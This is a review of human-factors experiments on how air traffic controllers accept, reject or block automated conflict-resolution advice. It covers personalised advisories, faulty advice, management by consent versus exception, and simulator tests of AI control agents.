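Half of the advisories were conformal, meaning they copied the controller's own earlier solution to the same traffic conflict. The rest copied a colleague's solution that moved the other aircraft, or used a different type or direction of manoeuvre. The controllers believed that software had produced all the advisories. Earlier projects had tried to build software that solved traffic conflicts as a controller would, but could not guarantee a match. Replaying a controller's recorded solution guaranteed a match, though only with what the controller had done a few weeks before.

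Each advisory appeared on a ring around one of the two aircraft. Coloured segments of the ring marked headings that would bring that aircraft too close to another, so a controller could quickly see whether the advised heading was clear. The researchers also told the controllers that every advisory would resolve the traffic conflict, though not always in the best way, and encouraged them to find solutions they preferred. Controllers were therefore more likely to reject an advisory because they preferred another solution than because they suspected the advice was dangerous.

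### What affected acceptance

The experiment varied whose solution the controller received, whether the system worked by consent or by exception, and how complex the traffic was. The busier scenarios had 8 to 14 aircraft in the sector at any time, and the quieter ones had 3 to 8.

After each run, controllers rated their agreement with the advisory from 1 to 100. The table shows these ratings in standard deviations above or below the average.

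| | Accepted | Agreement | Average response time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Own solution** | 75.0% | +0.23 | 4.9 seconds |
| **Colleague's solution** | 56.6% | −0.23 | 5.9 seconds |
| **High complexity** | 74.6% | +0.16 | 5.1 seconds |
| **Low complexity** | 57.0% | −0.16 | 5.7 seconds |

All these differences were statistically significant except the effect of complexity on response time, which narrowly missed.

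Controllers preferred their own solutions, but this may partly have been a preference for common solutions over unusual ones. When most controllers resolve a traffic conflict the same way, a contrasting solution has to come from the minority. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare how often controllers accepted the same solution when it was their own and when it was not.

Busy traffic raised acceptance almost as much as receiving one's own solution did. Westin suggests that controllers may not have fully evaluated the advice under time pressure. Several said they became reactive and cut short their own assessment when workload was high. Because every advisory in this experiment was sound, checking less would have improved their results, but it could have led them to miss faults if some advisories had been wrong.

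However, the busy and quiet scenarios also contained different traffic conflicts. Working without advice, 15 of the 16 controllers in one busy scenario and all 16 in the other chose the same aircraft to pass ahead in at least three of their four attempts. In the two quiet scenarios, only 7 and 13 did. The busy scenarios may have had more obvious solutions, which would also make the advice easier to accept.

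### Consent and exception did not differ

Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory. If they did neither, it lapsed under management by consent but took effect under management by exception. The researchers detected no difference between the two arrangements and merged the results before running their statistical tests.

This is weak evidence that consent and exception work equally well. In both conditions, controllers saw the same advisory with the same accept and reject buttons, and they seldom let the time run out. Westin acknowledges that the practical difference was subtle.

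A controller who always presses a button makes an explicit decision under either arrangement, so a useful comparison would need controllers who were sometimes too busy to answer before an advisory expired.

### How many of their own solutions they refused

TU Delft reports that controllers rejected 61 of 256 replays of their own solutions (23.8 per cent), while Westin's thesis gives 64 (25 per cent). The higher figure fits the other results better. Controllers accepted 337 of 512 advisories in total, and 145 of those they accepted were colleagues' solutions, which leaves 192 of their own accepted and 64 rejected. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

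Controllers rejected 111 of the 256 solutions that came from colleagues. Giving them their own solutions instead reduced rejections by about two-fifths. A mismatch between the machine's approach and the controller's explains some wrongful rejections, but more than half would have remained even if the machine had perfectly copied what the controller did before.

Controllers took an average of 6.0 seconds to reject one of their own solutions and 7.2 seconds to reject a colleague's. The researchers had expected controllers to reject a colleague's solution faster, because it would be further from what they had in mind. Westin suspects that some of the controllers' own solutions that they rejected on replay no longer matched how they would resolve the traffic conflict. They might have learned something since the first session, or never had a settled way of resolving it.

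### Was it the machine, the display or the controller?

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three possible reasons for the rejections. Controllers might distrust machines, not understand the advice, or resolve the same traffic conflict differently at different times.

The participants were five experienced controllers and nine trainees, all Swedish. The automation needed their consent before acting on an advisory, and they had 30 seconds to answer. In the planted traffic conflict, two aircraft converged at a right angle at the same speed, so neither was the obvious one to move. Each participant first resolved this conflict four times without advice. The researchers then based the conformal advisories, which were meant to match the participant's own solution, on that person's most consistent approach,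 so they did not always repeat an earlier solution exactly.

#### Believed source

The five experienced controllers received 20 advisories, some of which they believed came from another controller and the rest from automation. They accepted 19. The one they rejected matched the controller's own approach and was labeled as coming from automation.

The controllers rejected almost no solutions, so the test couldn't show whether distrust of machines causes rejections. They rated the supposed human's solutions as safer and more like their own, although both sources gave the same solutions, but this preference hardly affected what they accepted.

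Two of the five said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. One participant explained, "Had no reason to distrust them." That was reasonable, because the researchers had said every advisory was safe.

#### Display

The nine trainees used two versions of the ring. The simpler one showed which headings were clear at the aircraft's present speed. The fuller one showed this for every speed the aircraft could fly, and made it easier to see where the other aircraft was.

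Trainees accepted 13 of 18 advisories with each display. They said that the fuller display helped them understand why the system had suggested a solution, but that it was more cluttered. They accepted 14 of 18 advisories that matched their own approach and 12 of 18 that did not. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016), which also reports on nine trainees in two simulations, likewise found no significant effect of matching.

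The fuller display may also have changed what the trainees wanted to do. They tended to use speed changes more often with it, but the researchers had identified each trainee's approach from runs with the simpler display. A system that has learned a controller's habits might therefore need to relearn them when the display changes.

#### Consistency

The researchers also examined the solutions that all 30 participants in the Irish and Swedish experiments had produced without advice. Controllers were fairly consistent about broad choices, such as which aircraft should pass ahead, but much less so about the type of manoeuvre or the direction of the turn. In 63 attempts at one of the Shannon traffic conflicts, controllers produced 32 different solutions, and only one of the 16 controllers was consistent down to the direction of the change.

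Even the broad consistency may be weaker than it sounds. The researchers counted controllers as consistent if they made the same choice in at least three of four attempts. Someone choosing between two options by coin toss would meet that standard 62.5 per cent of the time, because only 6 of the 16 possible sequences split two and two.

At Shannon, between 50 and 81 per cent of controllers were consistent in whether they sent the aircraft they were controlling in front of the other aircraft or behind it, which is not clearly better than chance. All five experienced Swedish controllers were consistent on this measure, but five controllers choosing at random would all have met it about one time in ten. The near-unanimous choices about which aircraft should pass ahead in the busy Shannon scenarios are stronger evidence of a settled strategy.

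Other research suggests that controllers vary. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) reviews 16 papers, including work by Guleria and colleagues on eight controllers. Some nearly always chose the same type of manoeuvre, while others were more flexible. Experience may make controllers more consistent, but few controllers were studied.

#### The explanation that survives

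Inconsistency is the best explanation of the three. Westin, Borst and Hilburn concluded that the rejections at Shannon could have happened because individual controllers don't always resolve traffic conflicts the same way. They added that they might have defined a controller's approach wrongly, for instance by copying the controller's choice of aircraft when the controller cared more about which one passed ahead.

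If controllers accept every replay that matches what they would do today, and reject 43 per cent of the others, as they would a colleague's solutions, then roughly 58 per cent of the replays would have to be out of date to produce an overall rejection rate of 25 per cent. That much inconsistency is high but believable for exact manoeuvres, since the most common solution in one Shannon scenario accounted for less than a quarter of all attempts.

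None of this proves that inconsistency caused the rejections. The best test would be to check what controllers did right after rejecting one of their own solutions. If they chose a different manoeuvre, they had probably changed their minds. If they entered the same manoeuvre by hand, they had objected to receiving advice, and making the advice more personal wouldn't help.

### Teaching software to imitate controllers

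Copying a recording works only for a traffic conflict the controller has already resolved. A practical system would have to predict what the controller would do about a new conflict. The MAHALO project tried to build such a system with machine learning. *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Nunes, Borst and colleagues, 2021) set out the plan and predicted that controllers would accept advice tailored to them more readily than advice designed to be optimal.

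The experiments followed in 2022, with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, of whom the researchers analysed 32. These controllers were far more experienced than the group at Shannon, averaging 21 years in Italy and 16.5 in Sweden. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, compared three kinds of advice:

- **Personal:** based on how that controller had resolved the same traffic conflict in an earlier session.
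- **Group:** produced by a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers.
- **Optimised:** produced by software that tried to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour, without using the controllers' solutions.

Each controller had resolved 36 traffic conflicts in the earlier session, which was too few to train a reliable personal model. So the researchers looked for patterns in each controller's solutions and wrote the personal advisories themselves. The group model had enough data to work.

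Controllers could accept an advisory unchanged, alter it slightly or replace it. In Sweden they could also reject it outright. The table shows which advice they agreed with most in the two traffic conflicts, one with the aircraft meeting at 68 degrees and the other at 134.

| | 68 degrees | 134 degrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Italy, 18 controllers** | Optimised above personal and group | No overall difference |
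| **Sweden, 14 controllers** | Personal and optimised above group | Personal and group above optimised |

Personal advice did clearly better than optimised advice in only one of the four cases, and clearly worse in another. Where it did worse, the Italian controllers generally rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the advice the researchers had modelled on them.

Westin and colleagues concluded that personalisation makes an advisory system more acceptable, but their mixed results don't support such a general claim. They attribute the mixed results partly to inconsistency, since most controllers varied which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much room they left. The researchers had only six attempts from which to work out each controller's approach to a given traffic conflict. The optimised advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy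 it came early and left a gap of 6 to 7 nautical miles between the aircraft, while in Sweden it came late and left more than 10.

That gap may matter more than the details of the manoeuvre. Controllers whose usual gap was close to the one in the optimised advice tended to respond more favourably to that advice. The researchers report 11 significant differences of this sort, 10 of them in the expected direction. If they tested all seven measures in every condition, they made 84 comparisons, and about four would have been significant by chance. The pattern is promising but needs a separate test. If it holds, a controller might set a preferred gap and let the software find the best way to achieve it, and the software wouldn't need to imitate the controller's habits.

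MAHALO also varied how much the system explained. The fullest version showed the ring and a written reason that included the intended gap. More explanation did not increase acceptance overall, and controllers who preferred a different gap tended to alter the advice more once the explanation made the mismatch clear. Westin and colleagues therefore argue that explanations should help people make an informed decision, even if they sometimes accept less of the advice as a result.

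More recently, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) took up the related question of how to divide tasks between controllers and automation. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* looks at automation that adjusts to demand while keeping controllers engaged and in charge. It leaves open whether software can learn one controller's approach well enough to make its advice more acceptable, the question MAHALO was designed to answer.

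### The danger of familiar advice

Westin warns that personalised advice can increase trust and acceptance regardless of how well the system performs. The higher acceptance at Shannon meant fewer wrongful rejections, but if controllers had simply become more willing to accept anything familiar, they would also have missed more faults.

Signal detection theory can be used to estimate how many more faults controllers might miss if advice were more familiar. At Shannon, controllers rejected 43 per cent of sound advisories from colleagues and 25 per cent of their own. If they could tell sound from faulty advice equally well in both cases, with an invented d′ of 1.8, they would miss about 5 per cent of faults in their colleagues' advice and 13 per cent in their own. Making the advice more familiar would then have reduced wrongful rejections by two-fifths but more than doubled the missed faults.

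Familiarity might also change how well controllers tell the two apart. A controller who knows a manoeuvre well may notice at once when something about it is wrong. But familiarity could also make errors harder to notice, because software that imitates a controller can reproduce the controller's poor decisions, as Nunes and colleagues acknowledge. A controller who tends to overlook a certain kind of aircraft would then receive advice that overlooks it too.

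Controllers at Shannon responded faster to their own solutions, which could mean that they checked them more efficiently or that they checked them less. Every advisory in MUFASA and its Swedish follow-ups was safe, so those experiments can't show which. Researchers would need to plant faults in both familiar and unfamiliar advice and measure how many of them controllers caught in each.

Advice that matches a controller's own approach is easily mistaken for correct advice. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, a paper from MAHALO, sorts systems by whether they match the controller's approach and whether the controller understands them. It calls a system that meets both conditions "Perfect AI" and describes it as "doing the right thing", although such a system could still send two aircraft too close together.

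The controllers were open to using the system but less keen to accept every solution without inspecting it first, according to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, a European Union summary of MAHALO.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggest using familiar advice to introduce a new system. At first, the software would closely match each controller's own solutions. Once the controller trusted it, it would gradually offer better solutions that the controller would not have chosen. This could overcome the initial reluctance that keeps people from learning whether a system is any good. But the controller would have come to trust the software because of advice that was familiar and therefore easy to judge, and would then be relying on that trust as the advice became harder to check.

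## Controllers given faulty resolution advisories

Fitri Trapsilawati's experiments in Singapore come closer to a real test of consent than MUFASA did, because some of the resolution advisories that controllers had to accept or reject were wrong.

*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021), a NASA talk by one of Trapsilawati's co-authors, describes what a faulty advisory looked like. The software advises one of two converging aircraft to climb, which resolves their conflict but takes the climbing aircraft into the path of a third. A controller who checks only the first two aircraft will find that the advice works, much as a 757 pilot could confirm a new runway and miss the deleted limits.

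One advisory in six was faulty. Wickens combined two experiments with 48 participants, all with some air traffic control experience. They handled several blocks of traffic with software that was always right before it failed.

### The first failure

*Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display* (Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the advisories improved participants' performance in resolving traffic conflicts by 13.7 per cent and cut their workload by 46.4 per cent, compared with working unaided. Performance dropped when the software gave its first faulty advisory.

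Performance here means the share of traffic conflicts that participants resolved without letting any aircraft get too close together. A participant who approved the climb, then noticed the third aircraft and turned the climbing one away in time, would count as a success. One who rightly refused the climb but then chose a bad manoeuvre would count as a failure. The drop in performance therefore shows that faulty advice did harm, but it doesn't measure how often participants approved that advice.

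Wickens concentrates on the first failure because people respond worst to a failure they don't expect. Once the software has sent one aircraft into another's path, participants know it can happen and may start looking for it. This makes the first failure a better guide to real operations than an average over the session. If only one advisory in several thousand were faulty, a controller might go months between bad ones, and each would come as a surprise.

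Each participant can have only one first failure, which limits the data. Half of the 48 participants had an extra display, so each group supplied 24 observations. A difference of 30 percentage points between the groups would be about seven people.

The extra display was a vertical situation display, the side view that Olson recommended for pilots. On an ordinary radar display, a controller must work out from the altitude labels whether a climb will cross another aircraft's path, but on the side view the controller can see it. Trapsilawati and colleagues found that the display offset the loss of performance at the first failure by 30 per cent, although it is unclear from their abstract whether this means 30 percentage points or 30 per cent of the loss.

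The results give Olson's recommendation some direct support, at least for altitude faults. A side view would be much less useful if the software advised a turn into another aircraft at the same altitude.

Wickens thinks the display helped by improving participants' awareness of the traffic, which the researchers measured with questions about details such as a flight's relative altitude. But the display improved awareness more when the advisories were perfectly reliable and performance more when they failed, so general awareness may be only part of the explanation. The display may also have helped by putting the third aircraft where the participant was already looking.

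Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017), in *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control*, found that the advisories and the side view helped both licensed controllers and novices, even when the advisories were imperfect. This finding compares performance with and without the aids, so it does not show whether licensed controllers caught more of the faults than novices, as might be expected.

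### Aids that look for traffic conflicts

Researchers have studied licensed controllers more closely with a different kind of aid, which warns of a traffic conflict but leaves the controller to resolve it. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots and controllers would share responsibility for decisions. A reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. With an inaccurate aid, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than with no aid.

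Rovira and Parasuraman (2010) compared the effects of missed conflicts and false alarms, also with certified controllers. *Separation Management*, an FAA review by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), gives the results as effect sizes, the difference from unaided performance in standard deviations. One aid detected two-thirds of the traffic conflicts and never gave a false alarm. Controllers did about as well with it as without it (effect size 0.07). The other aid detected every conflict, but a quarter of its alerts were false. It improved performance significantly (effect size 0.49).

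An average effect close to zero can hide a serious problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controllers detect 80 per cent of traffic conflicts unaided. With an aid that catches two-thirds of all conflicts, they detect 95 per cent of those it catches but only 50 per cent of those it misses. Their overall rate is still 80 per cent, but they are now far more likely to miss the conflicts that the aid misses. Metzger and Parasuraman found this pattern in the traffic conflict that controllers detected better without the aid.

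Rein and colleagues tried to work out how reliable an aid must be to help on average. They combined 34 comparisons from 12 studies and fitted a straight line:

effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64.

The line crosses zero at a reliability of about 65 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 39 to 72 per cent. As in the icing example, this is a break-even point, above which an aid would be expected to do more good than harm. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group. Without those two, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a break-even point.

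Only Rovira and Parasuraman's study used certified controllers. Their results fall close to the line, but there are too few data points to show that the break-even point is the same for professionals as for students. The nearest comparison is a 2007 study in which student pilots detected traffic conflicts with an aid that was 83 per cent reliable. Its two effect sizes were 1.06 and 0.13, and neither was significant. Both groups could benefit from an imperfect aid, but the tasks differed too much to show which group benefited more.

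An "80 per cent reliable" conflict detector and an "80 per cent reliable" source of advisories may be very different in quality. Most pairs of aircraft never come close to each other, so a detector is usually correct to give no alert, and its score depends on how many of these cases are counted. Rein and colleagues assessed the FAA's own conflict-detection software and found that its reliability was above the top of the confidence interval if they counted all these cases, and below the bottom if they counted none. An advisory is easier to score because it either works or doesn't.

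Neither Metzger and Parasuraman nor Rovira and Parasuraman asked controllers to approve an action, which limits what their results can show about consent. When a detection aid misses a traffic conflict, the controller has to notice it without a prompt. A faulty advisory prompts the controller and provides a specific manoeuvre to examine, which should make the fault easier to catch.

However, checking a manoeuvre means looking for new traffic conflicts it might cause, so a controller who has come to rely on software to detect conflicts may be poorly prepared to do it. The software may not help either. If the same program detects conflicts and proposes solutions, and it has the wrong altitude for the third aircraft, it will advise the climb without warning of the new conflict.

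Resolution advisories could also be riskier than detection aids because they automate more of the controller's task. Wickens compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. In one experiment, people moved a simulated robotic arm by hand, followed a guidance line on the screen or let an autopilot follow the line. The autopilot gave the best results until the last trial, when wrong coordinates led the arm towards a table. People using the autopilot then did worst, while the guidance line had brought some of the benefit with little harm. It is still unclear whether the same is true in air traffic control, because Trapsilawati's experiments did not include a failure of the detection aid for comparison.

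### Students who followed half of the wrong advice

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, counted how often people followed wrong advice, but their participants were psychology undergraduates steering a simulated ship. The students took part online, on their own computers, for course credit.

In each of 40 short scenarios, another ship approached. After 16 seconds, a decision aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The student had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose a manoeuvre, and couldn't change it. A score then showed how safe and efficient the choice was and whether it followed the rules for avoiding collisions at sea. The students made the turn themselves, so this too was advice and not a request for consent.

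| | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Students** | 72 | 56 |
| **Wrong turn recommendations** | 4 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
| **Followed when correct** | 72% | 75.3% |
| **Followed when wrong** | 68% | 56.6% |

The difference between correct and wrong advice was significant only in the second experiment. The published figures for that experiment don't quite agree. Students followed 45.9 per cent of wrong advice to turn left and 53.8 per cent of wrong advice to turn right, but the overall figure is higher than both. By either set of figures, they followed roughly half of the wrong advice.

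In the second experiment, students refused 43.4 per cent of wrong recommendations and 24.7 per cent of correct ones, which gives a signal detection sensitivity (d′) of about 0.5. In the first experiment, d′ is about 0.1, barely better than refusing at random. These are rough figures calculated from group averages, but both are far below the 1.8 of the two invented controllers used earlier to explain the measure.

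Even the better result may overstate how well the students spotted wrong advice. In the second experiment, the aid made all its mistakes on medium and hard problems, where the two possible turns would leave the ships at similar distances. Students were also less willing to follow correct advice on the hard problems, so they may have refused some wrong recommendations because the problem looked difficult, without noticing the error.

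#### A confidence score that didn't help

In the second experiment, half of the students also saw a confidence score for each of the aid's recommendations. They followed 60.6 per cent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51.3 per cent among students who saw no score. The difference was not significant, and there was no sign that the score helped students refuse bad advice.

The score didn't explain any of the system's reasoning, so the result doesn't show that such explanations are useless. The score was also a poor guide to how often the aid was right.

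| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Correct recommendations | Recommendations followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Low** | 75–80% | 9 of 9 | 80.6% |
| **Medium** | 70–74% | 8 of 11 | 73.4% |
| **High** | 65–69% | 7 of 12 | 64.3% |

The aid was always right on the easy problems and right only 58 per cent of the time on the hard ones, but its confidence scores for the two differed by no more than 15 percentage points. Even a perfectly accurate score would not have solved the problem, because a student who refused all the advice on the hard problems would have avoided five missed faults but wrongly rejected seven correct recommendations. The score could help students decide when to look more closely, but they still had to work out which recommendations were wrong.

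This may be why the side view helped Trapsilawati's participants but the score did not help the students. The side view shows the third aircraft, which is the reason to refuse the advisory. The difference could also be due to the participants' experience, or to altitude being easier to display than the future paths of two ships.

Explaining the aid beforehand seemed more promising. Pharmer and colleagues told students in both experiments that the aid took the collision rules into account as well as safety and efficiency. Students followed 68 per cent of the wrong recommendations in the first experiment, compared with 85 per cent in an earlier study whose aid ignored those rules. Students given the explanation were also more willing to follow good advice that broke the usual rule of turning right. But the researchers had changed the aid as well as the instructions, so the explanation can't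 be assumed to account for all of the improvement.

The students' trust in the aid only moderately predicted whether they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.45 in the first experiment, so differences in trust accounted for about a fifth of the variation in behaviour. In the second experiment it was 0.59 with the confidence score and 0.67 without it. Asking controllers whether they trust a system is therefore a weak substitute for planting faults and seeing what they approve.

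### Malfunctions that controllers did not approve

Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, tested professional controllers with automation that malfunctioned in dense traffic. Twenty controllers took part at the École Nationale de l'Aviation Civile in Toulouse, and the researchers analysed data from 17. The traffic usually included more than 15 aircraft, with up to three conflicts to resolve at once.

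The controllers worked for eight minutes with a high level of automation, eight with ordinary tools, and eight with the high level again but with malfunctions. One of the tools resolved traffic conflicts by slightly changing the speed of the aircraft, and informed the controller with a clock symbol on the aircraft's label. It did not need the controllers' approval for these changes, so it was closer to management by exception, at about level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

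During the malfunctions, the tool marked some aircraft as dealt with although it had not resolved the traffic conflict. Another tool warned of traffic conflicts that made no sense. The first failure is especially awkward for controllers, because a symbol that should mean "resolved" gives them a reason to look elsewhere. Under management by consent, the controller would at least have received a proposed speed change to check.

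Borghini and colleagues wanted to relate brain activity to performance, but their performance measure can't show how well controllers caught the malfunctions. Every minute, a window appeared in which controllers reported how satisfied they were with their handling of the traffic. The researchers divided an expert's rating of each controller by the controller's own rating, then gave higher scores to those who responded faster. A controller who noticed a malfunction late and rated their own work harshly could score higher than one who was satisfied.

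All the controllers also went through the three phases in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the last one. The simulation is a realistic example of how automation can fail in dense traffic, but it adds little evidence on faulty proposals.

### Time to decide and time to recover

The students refused wrong advice more often than correct advice, at least when a quarter of the turn recommendations were wrong and the students received a score after every decision. But they were poor at telling the two apart. Licensed controllers know far more about their task and may well do better. The evidence for this is indirect, because Trapsilawati's results combine the decision to approve with everything the controller did afterwards, and the other controllers were not judging proposals.

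The effect of time pressure is less clear than Olson and Sarter's results suggest. In one of Trapsilawati's experiments, 24 participants worked with reliable advisories, no advisories, and two types of unreliable advisories. In one unreliable type, a faulty advisory would soon cause a second traffic conflict, while in the other it left more time. In a smaller experiment by the same group, 12 students with some knowledge of air traffic control did better under high time pressure than under low, which surprised the researchers.

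One possible reason is that an imminent danger is easier to see. The controller may notice the third aircraft at a glance if it is a minute away, but has to project both flight paths forward to discover the problem if it is ten minutes away. The more distant conflict leaves more time for recovery, but is harder to spot when the request for approval arrives. For the 757 pilots, by contrast, a shorter deadline meant less time to examine the same kind of clearance. To separate these effects, researchers would need to vary the time to answer independently of the time until the fault causes harm.

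A short deadline could also make people worse at telling good proposals from bad ones, or just more willing to approve proposals. In MUFASA, controllers accepted proposals more often in busy traffic, which fits the second possibility but doesn't rule out the first.

Suppose haste left the students' d′ at 0.5 but made them half a standard deviation more inclined to accept recommendations. They would then refuse about 12 per cent of correct recommendations instead of 25, and about 25 per cent of wrong ones instead of 43. Anyone who looked only at the correct recommendations would think haste had improved their decisions, although they would be accepting about three-quarters of the wrong ones.

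## Controllers approving resolutions in very heavy traffic

As traffic grows, controllers have more resolutions to approve and more aircraft to check each one against. A sector, the block of airspace that one controller handles, has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of aircraft when it holds n aircraft, so going from 18 aircraft to 36 raises the number of pairs from 153 to 630. The controller or the automation has to find the few pairs that will come too close to each other.

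Hunt, Homola and colleagues write in *Controller Inhibition of Automated Conflict Resolutions in a Maximum NextGen Condition* that nobody can be fully aware of a sector with 30 or more aircraft without automated help, which was a starting assumption of NASA's research on keeping aircraft apart. If this is right and a controller still has to approve every resolution, how fast the controller can check them could limit how many aircraft the sector can take.

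### Four ways of dividing the work

In August 2012, NASA's Ames Research Center ran a two-week simulation of five adjacent high-altitude sectors near Cleveland. Five experienced controllers each ran a sector, and two more acted as supervisors. Mercer, Homola and colleagues describe four versions of the work, from near-current practice to almost full automation, in *Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments*. The traffic limits below come from *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, by Mercer, Gomez and colleagues.

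| Version | Aircraft limit per sector | Aircraft with data link | Who detects traffic conflicts | Who chooses the resolution | Whose approval it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Baseline** | 18 | None | Controller, helped by software | Controller | Controller's |
| **Minimum** | 22 | 25% | Controller, helped by software | Controller, who can test a plan on screen | Controller's |
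| **Moderate** | 27 | 50% | Controller, helped by software | Controller, or software on request | Controller's |
| **Maximum** | 36 | 100% | Automation | Automation within set limits, otherwise controller | Nobody's within the limits, otherwise controller's |

The Moderate version used management by consent. When the software warned of a traffic conflict, the controller could ask it for a resolution, then send, change or discard the result. When a loss of separation was less than three minutes away, the software also suggested emergency turns, but the controller had to issue them.

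The Maximum version was mostly management by exception. The automation could send a resolution once the predicted loss of separation was no more than eight minutes away. It left the problem to the controller if the resolution would cause too much disruption, for example a delay of 90 seconds or a turn of 60 degrees. It also sent emergency turns by itself two minutes before the predicted loss. Controllers could block it from sending anything to a particular aircraft. They were not accountable for a loss of separation if the automation failed to detect the conflict, warn them of it or issue an emergency turn.

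Each version took two days, one for training and one for six 40-minute runs. The researchers always ran the versions in the same order because participants in rehearsals had trouble keeping them straight. The controllers therefore had more practice with the tools by the time they reached the Maximum version, which also had more traffic and more automation.

### Asking for a resolution

In *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment*, Homola, Morey and colleagues examined the Moderate version. The software displayed traffic conflicts 1,073 times, and the controllers asked for a resolution in 22 per cent of these cases. They implemented 46 per cent of the 258 resolutions they saw.

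The other 54 per cent were not necessarily wrongful rejections, because controllers could request a resolution just to see what the software would do and then easily discard it. They could also specify which aircraft to move or whether they preferred a turn or a change of altitude. They rated the tool highly, so the low rate of use doesn't seem to reflect a general distrust of it.

Controllers' decisions depended partly on how easily they could carry out a resolution. They could send a new route straight to an aircraft with data link, but had to read it out to one without. When a traffic conflict involved one aircraft of each kind, they moved only the aircraft with data link in 56 per cent of cases and only the other aircraft in 38 per cent. In the Minimum version, where they had to give all such instructions by voice, they more often moved the aircraft without data link.

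The Moderate version caused difficulties with both safety and acceptability. Gomez (2013) also singled it out because the automation had an unexpected effect there. Part of the reason may be how quickly the traffic conflicts multiplied. Percentages reported by Mercer and colleagues imply that controllers dealt with about 145 conflicts in the Minimum version and 340 in the Moderate one. The number of conflicts more than doubled, although the aircraft limit rose by less than a quarter and the number of possible aircraft pairs would have risen by only about half.

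In the Moderate version, the software also first detected 13 per cent of these traffic conflicts with three minutes or less remaining, compared with 4 per cent in the Maximum version. That leaves a controller little time to request a resolution, check it and read it to a pilot.

### Letting the automation act

Overall performance was best in the Maximum version, although it had the most traffic. Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues (2013) report in *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team* that after traffic built up, the sectors averaged about 23 to 29 aircraft, with peaks well over 30. Controllers rated their workload from 1 to 6 during each run. All five averages were towards the low end, and two controllers never rated it above 2.

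Mercer and colleagues report losses of separation during the wider simulation, but there were only two in the Maximum version. In both, the aircraft were at least 4.5 nautical miles apart, where 5 were required. Cabrall and colleagues attributed one to a person playing a pilot who disobeyed an instruction, and the other to a mistake in the traffic scenario.

Controllers and automation sent 709 changes of route, altitude or speed by data link. Of these, 558 dealt with a traffic conflict that the automation had detected. The automation sent 288 of the 558 without involving a controller, and controllers sent 97 before the automation had started working on the problem. Controllers sent the other 151 changes when the automation had detected no conflict.

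The controllers used this freedom very differently. The one in sector 49 left much of the work to the automation and never reported feeling rushed. The one in sector 38 often acted first and wrote, "I don't always trust the solutions the computer comes up with". The emergency system could only turn aircraft, and several controllers disliked these turns because stopping a climb would often have been simpler.

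Some of this difference may come from the sectors rather than the controllers' personal preferences. The Sector 49 controller had more time and space, and fewer aircraft there were climbing or descending. The researchers would have had to rotate the controllers between sectors to separate the two effects.

### Stepping in before time runs out

Hunt and colleagues studied when controllers blocked the automation. They did so in 51 traffic conflicts, and the controllers in sectors 38 and 79 accounted for 40 of these. The time left in those 40 was:

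| Time to predicted loss of separation | Traffic conflicts in which the controller blocked the automation |
| --- | --- |
| **Seven minutes or more** | 8 |
| **Three to seven minutes** | 20 |
| **Two to three minutes** | 9 |
| **Less than two minutes** | 3 |

These two controllers were more likely to block the automation when less time remained. They may have wanted to prevent an emergency turn, or may not have trusted the automation when there was no time for a backup plan. False alarms are also easier to recognise as the aircraft get closer.

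In 19 of the 40 cases, the controller judged that the aircraft would pass safely and waited. In 16, the controller changed an aircraft's altitude. Sometimes the controller knew something that the automation had not taken into account. In one case, the controller in sector 38 had already solved the problem, but the warning came back because the pilot had not yet carried out the instruction. The controller blocked the automation so that it wouldn't issue a different instruction.

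This is a useful kind of veto, but it only shows what happened when controllers noticed something they wanted to stop, not how many bad resolutions they would have missed. Blocking an aircraft also created work, because it stopped routine messages such as frequency changes, and the controller then had to watch that aircraft. Blocks lasted 115 seconds on average.

At least twice, controllers blocked the automation because they were bored. One responded to a new traffic conflict with "Oh, got something to do!" Controllers could manage twice the normal traffic when the automation didn't need their approval, but this may have left some of them with too little to do.

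### Examining an AI agent as if it were a trainee

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Carvell, Thomas and colleagues tested software that controls traffic without asking anyone to approve its instructions. The researchers, from the UK air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, adapted the simulator exams from NATS's basic course for trainee controllers. UK regulations set the requirements for this course.

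The researchers tested two agents. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, while Falcon searches for efficient flight paths that meet the safety requirements. Each controlled traffic in three 30-minute exercises it had not seen before. An instructor watched and graded each run, and an assessor then decided whether the agent had passed or failed in each of four areas.

| Agent and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
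| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Falcon, January 2025** | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| **Hawk, January 2025** | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| **Hawk, August 2025** | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

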